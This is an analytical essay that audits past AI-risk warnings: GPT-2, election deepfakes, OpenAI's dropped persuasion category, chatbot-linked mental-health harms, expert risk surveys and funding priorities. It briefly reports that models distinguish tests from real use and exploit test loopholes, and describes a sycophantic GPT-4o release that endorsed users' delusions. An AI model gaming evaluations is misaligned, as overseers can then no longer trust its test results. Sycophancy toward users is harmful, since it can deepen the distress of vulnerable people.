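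"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a 2018 report, predicted that chatbots might win people's trust through long conversations, and perhaps eventually pose as someone else in a video chat. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the firm's finance chief and other colleagues. The report described this kind of impersonation six years in advance, although one large theft doesn't show how common such thefts have become.

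### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, but released only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave four examples of malicious use: writing misleading news, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing. OpenAI also allowed for malicious uses it couldn't yet anticipate.

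OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, by which time it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written the code, and the people discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning. Most of this talk had died down by May. Solaiman and colleagues thought media coverage of the original announcement had prompted it, so OpenAI's warning may have briefly increased interest in the misuse it was meant to prevent.

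Other laboratories and students built similar models during the nine-month delay, and at least one group published theirs, so the argument that the warning succeeded because the delay prevented misuse is not very convincing. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from less skilled attackers was "not as immediate" as they had thought, but they could not rule out that governments or sophisticated criminals were working on something undetected.

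OpenAI's warning was close to a false alarm about GPT-2, but it was right, if early, about language models in general. By May 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) was describing attackers' use of generative AI as "industrial-scale". OpenAI's announcement can be read as a prediction about either GPT-2 or language models in general, so an auditor has to decide which one OpenAI meant.

In 2019, OpenAI listed "more capable dialogue agents" among the benefits it expected from models like GPT-2, and Solaiman and colleagues listed chatbots as a beneficial use, under entertainment. Six years later, people were suing OpenAI over what its chatbot had said to their relatives.

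### The 2024 elections

Six weeks before the 2024 presidential election, more than half of Americans were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread misleading information, according to Brookings. Intelligence officials had warned that foreign governments would use AI to undermine trust in democracy. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum had called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk and said that AI was amplifying it.

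The most systematic check is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. It examined every case *WIRED* had collected of people using AI to make political content during the 2024 elections around the world, and estimated what similar content would have cost without AI. According to the summary quoted in Schneier's *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, half of the uses were not deceptive, and the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI. The researchers thought the public's demand for misinformation mattered more than the supply.

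The best-known American case was a fake recording of President Biden's voice, which voters received by phone in January. Its maker said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. PolitiFact notes that the episode stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Two of the most widespread falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and the government's response to two hurricanes, did not depend on AI.

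The Knight Institute researchers had predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse, so they were partly assessing their own forecast. They could also count only the cases that journalists had found. Seventy-eight known cases is a small number for a year of elections worldwide, but it is weak evidence about messages shared in private groups. Brookings accepts that the worst predictions did not come true but argues that there is too little data to conclude much more. PolitiFact quotes a researcher who thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties, which is a slower and less visible harm than a stolen election.

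### The scores, and where judgement enters

| Warning | Kind of harm | Mechanism | Scale | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds and exploits software flaws (2018) | Right | Right | Well below the scenario | Late by the five-year horizon |
| Criminals impersonate people on video calls (2018) | Right | Right | Unknown | Roughly right |
| Terrorists use AI-guided drones and robots (2018) | Right | Mostly wrong | Not reached | Too early |
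| People misuse GPT-2 (2019) | No strong evidence | No strong evidence | Too high | Too early |
| People misuse later language models (2019) | Right | Right | No figure given | No date given |
| AI fakes disrupt the 2024 elections | Right | Partly right | Too high | Wrong for 2024 |

The forecasters were right about the kind of harm in five of the six rows, but not clearly right about the scale in any. One would expect this from people extrapolating from crimes and propaganda they already knew. They could be fairly sure that someone would try the same things with AI, but had little basis for estimating how often or how soon.

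Several scores could reasonably be different. Brundage and colleagues wrote that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts" and that some might never happen, so marking WannaLaugh as too large is harsh. But excusing them for scenarios that failed should also mean giving them no credit for those that succeeded. The GPT-2 warning has two rows because it can be read in two ways, and an auditor who merged them could report either a hit or a miss. In most rows, defenders may also have reduced the harm because they took the warning seriously.

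Brundage and colleagues excluded job losses, the effects of competition between companies, and other indirect effects from the start, so none of these warnings can be faulted for missing them. They stated this limit openly and called the excluded threats "real, important, and urgent". The limit was sensible, because a report on everything would have been of little use to security officials. Still, the most influential early list of AI dangers included only those that involved an attacker.

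"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) covered digital, physical and political security but did not treat biological weapons as a separate area. Later warnings about biological weapons cannot yet be checked against events, because the evidence so far concerns what models can do. In 2025, Anthropic and then OpenAI introduced stronger safeguards for new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. No publicly known biological attack has depended on help from AI. The danger may be smaller than the companies feared, the safeguards may be working, or nobody capable may have tried yet. The absence of an attack is about equally likely under all three explanations.

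### The harm OpenAI was not measuring

OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, in addition to the familiar weapons risks. A model was a medium risk if it could write as persuasively as a typical newspaper opinion piece, a high risk if it matched someone capable of changing opinion across a whole country, and a critical risk if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI admitted that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep looking for what it called unknown unknowns.

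On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework when it adopted five criteria for tracking a danger. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) left persuasion to the company's rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse. The limits and investigations are aimed at people who use the model to influence others.

Ten days later, OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days. But in 2025 reports kept appearing of people whose delusions had grown during long conversations with chatbots, or who had discussed suicide with them. In August, the parents of a teenage boy who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused his death. On one day in November, lawyers filed seven more suits against the company in California, four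 of them over suicides.

In late December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, advertised for a new head of preparedness, the person in charge of the framework. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused 'Head of Preparedness'* (2025) quotes him as saying that the effect of models on mental health was "something we saw a preview of in 2025". He also said that models were beginning to find critical vulnerabilities. OpenAI had been testing for that ability since 2023, but it had no tracked category for effects on mental health.

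### How much harm have chatbots done?

OpenAI published its own estimates in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% seemed to have an unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to roughly 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

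The figures measure how many people in distress talk to ChatGPT, not how many it has harmed. About 5% of American adults seriously consider suicide in a given year, and some of them very likely mention it to a chatbot they use every day. Some may have felt better after the conversation.

The lawsuits can't settle the question either, because they contain allegations about single cases, and those cases wouldn't show the overall effect even if a court accepted every allegation. That effect is hard to detect. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide worldwide each year, so among 800 million people we would expect roughly 72,000 deaths a year if ChatGPT had no effect. If it raised or lowered the rate by 1%, there would be about 720 more or fewer deaths a year, a change too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the statistics.

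*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, by Fang, Liu and colleagues, is the best experiment from before OpenAI's decision. It was a collaboration between the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, published in March 2025. The researchers had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show how using one compares with not using one.

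Chatbots have probably contributed to serious harm in some individual cases, and large numbers of vulnerable people use them, but nobody knows the net effect on the population. This harm might still not qualify as severe under OpenAI's criteria. That is a fair defence of the framework, but a weaker defence of the company, because no other process was measuring the problem.

### Who had warned about dependence?

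Many people foresaw that human-seeming chatbots could distort users' thinking or win misplaced trust, some of them very early. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled his surprise that short exposure to it could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". In 2021, researchers at DeepMind included misplaced trust in human-seeming chatbots in a long taxonomy of harms from language models.

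The most precise warning came from the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard. In August 2023, he asked in the title of an editorial whether chatbots would "generate delusions in individuals prone to psychosis". He suggested they might, because chatting with one can feel so much like talking to a person while the user knows that it isn't one. He named a group of people, a mechanism and an outcome, so events could have proved him wrong, but like the others, he did not estimate the scale of the harm.

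OpenAI itself discussed emotional reliance in its August 2024 safety assessment of GPT-4o, noting that some early testers had used language suggesting they were forming a bond with the model. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, a Florida mother had been suing another company, Character.AI, for six months over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The day after the revision, Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted the researcher Courtney Radsch, who objected that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous to individuals such as children".

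Dependence on chatbots was therefore a listed danger that OpenAI did not track. The promised search for unknown unknowns would not have helped much, because this danger was already known.

Dependence on chatbots is only partly a case of displacement. Chatbots took over a role that friends, relatives and therapists had held, and no attacker was involved, so someone looking for misuse would have found nothing. But a model that endorses a user's delusions is also plainly defective, and OpenAI could withdraw it, as it did in April. By contrast, a software company can't quickly reverse an employer's decision to replace staff with its product.

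### Was it a mistake to stop tracking persuasion?

Critics have connected the two events, but the old persuasion category would probably not have prevented the sycophantic model's release. OpenAI designed its persuasion scale to measure whether a model could change people's minds, whereas a sycophantic model agrees with what they already believe. OpenAI had also rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion in 2024, and the 2023 rules allowed the company to release medium-risk models.

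An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn defended the decision. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with persuasion because it was hard to evaluate before release and vaguer than the danger of chemical or biological weapons. Others they interviewed disagreed. Oren Etzioni, whose organisation made tools to fight AI-manipulated content, called the decision a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive.

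Experiments published in 2026 support Etzioni on that point. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. On OpenAI's old scale, that is well above a typical opinion piece. It is debatable whether it reaches the level of someone who can change a whole country's opinion, but OpenAI would have had to consider that question because its 2023 rules did not allow the release of a high-risk model. The experiments also weaken the argument that nobody can measure persuasion.

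A second experiment, with 3,160 people, is more reassuring. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot covertly argue against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. On this evidence, the fear that an assistant could quietly change its users' politics over months looks exaggerated, at least for one policy and one chatbot.

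Even so, the small effect could matter if it reached everyone, because a single point can decide a close election. If a popular assistant covertly moved all voters by 1 point, a campaign that used open persuasion could achieve the same average change by having the conversation with only about 5% of voters (0.05 × 21 = 1.05). But the campaign would be easier to detect and answer, while people might never learn of the assistant's influence.

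OpenAI probably should have kept the category as a subject for research instead of dropping it altogether, though not for the reason critics usually give. It lost a way to measure political influence that would have become useful within about a year. Keeping the category would have done little for people who became dependent on ChatGPT. Helping them required tests of what a model does over many weeks with a lonely or unwell user.

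### What incident databases can show

Another way to look for missing categories is to collect harms as they happen and compare them with the lists. The AI Incident Database collects them from public reports, mostly news stories. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, up 56% from the year before, and highlighted fake intimate images and a chatbot's alleged role in a teenager's suicide. OpenAI's framework tracked neither kind of harm, but anyone who had read the database's entries in early 2025 would have found both.

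The next table compares the public record with the dangers OpenAI currently tracks.

| Danger | Public record of harm | Tracked by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Many cases, though the role of AI is often unclear | Yes |
| Biological weapons | No known attack that depended on AI | Yes |
| AI self-improvement | Not the kind of thing that appears as an incident | Yes |
| Political fakes | 78 known uses of AI in the 2024 elections, half not deceptive | No |
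| Mental-health harm from chatbots | News reports and lawsuits, cause disputed | No |
| Lost bargaining power | No single event to record | No |

The match is poor. Cyberattacks are the only danger that is both tracked and well documented. That alone doesn't show that OpenAI chose badly, because its framework is for catastrophes, and a catastrophe that has never happened leaves no record. An empty record is very weak evidence that a danger is small. If a disaster had the same chance of occurring every year, five years without one would show with 95% confidence only that the annual chance was below about 45%, because 0.55⁵ is roughly 0.05.

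Incident databases also depend on what journalists report, so they have much the same bias as the newspaper that Lichtenstein and colleagues read for their study of causes of death. A growing total may mean more harm, more use of AI or more interest from editors. Because an incident needs a date and a victim, the databases record fake videos and suicides much better than gradual changes. If employers stopped hiring beginners, payroll records would show it long before an incident database did, because no single missing vacancy would count as an incident.

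## Are there good reasons to put weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control first?

The absence of past cases is a poor objection to putting weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control first, because a company that starts preparing only after the first AI-assisted epidemic may be too late. Defenders of these priorities also argue that developers can test for all three before release and act directly on the results. They add that other laws already deal with many slow harms, and that a framework covering everything would constrain no one. These arguments are fairly strong for AI developers and weaker for governments, which have different tools.

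### Harms that leave no second chance

Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly because engineers learned from accidents. SaferAI's audit, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, explains that this may not work for AI because some harms, such as those from AI-enabled biological weapons or from losing control of autonomous systems, could be global or irreversible. There might be no chance to apply the lesson. A government can't recall a pathogen after its release, whereas it can respond to falling wages by changing its tax laws, and change them again if the first attempt fails.

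This is a good reason to put irreversible harms ahead of reversible ones, but slow harms can be irreversible too. Kulveit and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described in 2002 how evolutionary pressures might erode human values over a long period. Bostrom thought this could still matter for policy today, because decisions that people make soon could commit humanity to that outcome long before it arrives.

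A harm that takes decades to develop doesn't necessarily leave decades to respond, because people can act only after they recognise it. Suppose displacement would become irreversible after 20 years, people recognise the danger after 14, and a remedy takes eight years to pass and take effect. The remedy would come two years too late. Nobody knows the real figures for AI.

Jedlička expects public resistance to interrupt any gradual loss of influence, which would support addressing slow harms later. But the social mechanisms he lists also include path dependence, lock-in and attachment, which could make a harmful course harder to leave. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that neglecting less noticeable problems can itself lead to disempowerment. It predicts that once AI systems allocate resources according to what attracts attention,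 institutions will see human deliberation as a slow and expensive step and remove it. There is little evidence so far for or against this conjecture.

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable. The dilemma is less severe for measurement than for regulation, since a government that starts collecting better data on displacement now loses little if the danger turns out to be small.

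### What developers can test and block

A developer can question a model about laboratory work before release and withhold the model if its answers are good enough to be dangerous. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) defend this focus on the model for weapons, cyberattacks and misaligned AI. They argue that the model itself makes these harms possible, and that the businesses and people who use it would act too late or do too little to prevent the worst outcomes. One safeguard on a model can also reduce several risks.

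However, they assign dangers that arise from the structure of markets to competition policy, labour protection and government rather than to developers' safety teams. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the same research, suggests using these policies alongside technical measures.

How easy a danger is to test for doesn't show how large it is, though, and the tests are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report an "evaluation gap", in which a model's test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. In response, developers have kept loss of control among the dangers they consider and tried to improve their tests for it. They could do the same for displacement, starting with crude measures.

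Institutions also differ in which dangers they can act on. A parliament can rewrite a country's tax laws and OpenAI can't, so developers have a reasonable excuse, which parliaments lack, for leaving most of the work on displacement to others.

### Would a broader framework bind anyone?

California's recent history offers some support for narrow laws. According to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required shutdown controls and banned the release of unreasonably risky models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 under pressure from industry and national Democratic leaders. He then convened experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. SB 53 follows their advice, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

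Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 applies to about five to eight companies, and describes it as a way to gather evidence for later regulation. Anthropic endorsed it, noting that it largely matched what the company already did. This modest law passed where a more demanding bill had failed. The clearest difference between the two is in what they required companies to do, so the outcomes don't show that adding a slow danger to SB 53 would have prevented it from passing.

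The law's reporting duties are a better argument for keeping the list short. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. These deadlines would be hard to apply to a gradual loss of bargaining power, which has no obvious date from which to count.

Other duties in the same law would suit slow harms much better. Every three months, developers must send the emergency office an assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. Legislators could similarly require regular reports on how much of a model's commercial use replaces staff, without setting a threshold that blocks its release. This requirement would be specific enough to enforce, though it would only produce information.

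Defenders can also point out that labour inspectors, competition authorities and election officials have legal powers and experience that a safety team lacks. That is a good reason to leave ordinary job losses to them. It is less convincing for gradual disempowerment, because these institutions depend partly on the influence that people would be losing. For example, if unions became weaker, governments might enforce labour law less without repealing it.

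### How experts rank sudden and gradual risks

Saeri and colleagues ran the most detailed recent comparison of AI risks. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and can then revise their answers. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

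The experts considered 24 risks over the next five years. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carried on as before, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

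| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

On these figures, the experts consider centralisation of power almost as dangerous as weapons and cyberattacks. The 95% confidence intervals, 12.1–24.8% and 15.1–27.5%, overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% included centralisation of power. The experts also still saw about an 11% chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment, even with pragmatic efforts.

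But the category closest to gradual disempowerment, "loss of human agency and autonomy", was not among the five most severe risks or the five that stayed above 10% with pragmatic efforts. Centralisation of power can happen without much displacement, for example if a government uses AI to watch its opponents. The study is therefore good evidence that experts worry about some structural dangers, but much weaker evidence that they worry about gradual disempowerment.

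There are also reasons to treat the percentages with caution. The experts rated only their own fields, so the groups that judged weapons and power were partly different, and people may choose to study a danger because it worries them. A $100 billion loss and the deaths of a billion people both count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues add that the scale may be easier to picture for security harms than for gradual social change, which could have raised or lowered the ratings for slow harms.

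The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that included AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The survey asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

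Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks, and less often from deliberate use of AI as a weapon. An unintended error by an AI system running a power grid doesn't fit well into the categories that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google track, so their frameworks may leave out some sudden dangers as well as slow ones.

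Experts' estimates for much larger catastrophes depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert gave a 1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050 if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 5% chance if it is rapid. If progress is rapid, experts gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

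The 25% and the 5% don't show which danger should come first, because the deaths of more than 800 million people would be far worse than most political reversals. Those who expected more authoritarian states mentioned surveillance, censorship and repression, not displacement. But the forecast undermines the assumption that today's democratic institutions will still be there to correct slow harms later.

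*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that people assume the risk comes from rogue AI rather than from slow structural harms that accumulate. Others gave quite different answers, such as that people dismiss catastrophe as impossible.

### Which risk should get the next dollar?

A risk can be the most dangerous on a list and still not be the best use of extra money. It may already have plenty of funding, or there may be little that anyone can do about it. A simple formula takes this into account:

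Harm prevented per dollar = (probability × severity × share of harm prevented) / cost

Here, the share is the fraction of the expected harm that doubling the present effort would prevent, and the cost is the added effort, which equals the effort already spent.

The next table compares weapons and cyberattacks with centralisation of power. The probabilities come from Saeri and colleagues, the shares are loosely based on their work, and the severities and spending are invented. With pragmatic efforts, the chance of a catastrophe fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, a 43% reduction, and from 18% to 11% for centralisation of power, a 39% reduction. Saeri and colleagues warn that these reductions don't measure only how easily people can reduce each risk, since a higher starting figure also has further to fall.

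| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Centralisation of power |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 21% | 18% |
| Severity, in units of harm | 100 | 100 |
| Share of harm prevented | 43% | 39% |
| Expected harm prevented | 9 units | 7 units |
| Effort already spent | $400 million | $100 million |
| Harm prevented per extra $100 million | 2.25 units | 7 units |

Weapons and cyberattacks are a larger risk than centralisation of power, and doubling the effort against them would prevent more harm in total. But it would cost four times as much as doubling the effort against centralisation of power, so the next $100 million does about three times as much good if it is spent on preventing centralisation. The following table changes one assumption at a time.

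| Change | Weapons and cyberattacks | Centralisation of power | Higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 7 | Centralisation of power |
| Both have received $100 million | 9 | 7 | Weapons and cyberattacks |
| Doubling the effort prevents only 10% of the harm from centralisation | 2.25 | 1.8 | Weapons and cyberattacks |
| A weapons catastrophe is four times as bad | 9 | 7 | Weapons and cyberattacks |
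| Probabilities of 27.5% and 12.1% | 2.9 | 4.7 | Centralisation of power |

The last row uses the ends of the confidence intervals that most favour weapons, and the ranking still doesn't change. Every input counts equally in the formula, so the ranking reverses once any one of them shifts by a factor of about 3.1 in favour of weapons. For example, it would reverse if weapons and cyberattacks had received less than about 1.3 times as much money as centralisation of power, instead of four times. The probabilities can shift by less than a factor of two within their confidence intervals, but the spending and severity figures are invented and could easily be wrong by more than a factor of three.

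Developers and governments could reasonably set different priorities even if they agreed on the probabilities. If doubling its work on centralisation would let a developer prevent only 2% of the harm, the figure in the last column would be 0.36, far below the figure for weapons. A government with powers over tax and competition might prevent much more. This possible difference in what they can prevent is the best defence of the companies' priorities, but it doesn't justify governments copying them.

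The calculation also shows that a list of categories isn't enough to tell whether an institution gives security too much weight. It does so if moving its next dollar from security to displacement would prevent more harm, which depends on spending and results. A framework with three security categories and none for slow harms could be sensible if other organisations already spent enough on slow harms. An institution whose framework has equal numbers of each could still assign nearly all its staff to cyberattacks.

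Counts also depend on how people divide the dangers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories of dangerous capabilities and weapons overlap, and that an AI system that helps make a biological weapon could belong in both. Two of the eight risks in Bengio and colleagues' report are systemic, but this doesn't mean they consider systemic risks a quarter of the danger.

### If AI is a normal technology

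The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a sudden catastrophe is likely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. They reject the idea of a rapid jump to superintelligence, but present their account as the median outcome they expect, not a certainty.

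Their argument depends on separating progress in AI methods from its effects on the world. After researchers improve a method, companies need time to build products with it, and people and organisations need time to change how they work. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their staff to benefit from it.

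Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety requirements will further slow the adoption of AI where mistakes have serious consequences. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate when its maker tested it but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its developers had let it consider whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help it spot cases that doctors haven't noticed.

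The evidence on the speed of adoption is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey, now more than two years old, in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported at least 700 million weekly users of leading systems and faster adoption than for personal computers. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to that comparison, because a computer was expensive and a chatbot costs little to try. Hours of use would be a fairer measure than numbers of users.

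If AI spreads slowly, workers and governments will have more time to adjust to displacement. Slow adoption offers much less protection against weapons, since a biological attack might require only one group with a capable model. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk. It also argues that some of the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already proved false or soon will. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI is more persuasive than debate champions, which gives some support to the criticism about persuasion.

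Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, which means preparing society to absorb unexpected harm and adapt, instead of trying to predict and prevent all of it. They think drastic measures to control superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They still expect AI to have the drawbacks of earlier technologies under capitalism, such as inequality. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that they should have made it clearer that resilience also matters for diffuse risks. Their position therefore does not support a framework that covers only sudden catastrophes.

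### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Other critics object that warnings about future disasters divert attention from harm AI is doing now. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a similar argument and calls for immediate action on labour displacement, bias and the concentration of computing power. It quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, who said in November 2025 that AI was already killing people through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and the concentration of power.

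These critics share some worries with people who warn of gradual disempowerment, particularly about jobs and concentrated power. But the critics think unemployment and surveillance are bad enough to act on now, whether or not they lead to a permanent loss of human influence.

The best test of crowding out so far comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated the different risks.

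Reading about existential threats made people think AI more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Every group rated these harms as more likely than existential threats. But in the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop.

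A single set of headlines can't show what years of news coverage would do. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews the wider debate and similarly finds that attention to immediate concerns has not fallen, and has sometimes grown, alongside discussion of existential risk.

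Institutions may behave differently from newspaper readers. A person can worry about two dangers at once, but a safety researcher can't spend the same hour on both pathogens and employment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether catastrophic risks draw funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from other risks. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

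Researchers could test this by comparing budgets, job advertisements and parliamentary time before and after governments took up catastrophic risk. They would need to look at totals as well as shares. If a regulator's budget grew from $10 million to $50 million and the share for present harms fell from 80% to 30%, spending on those harms would still have risen from $8 million to $15 million.
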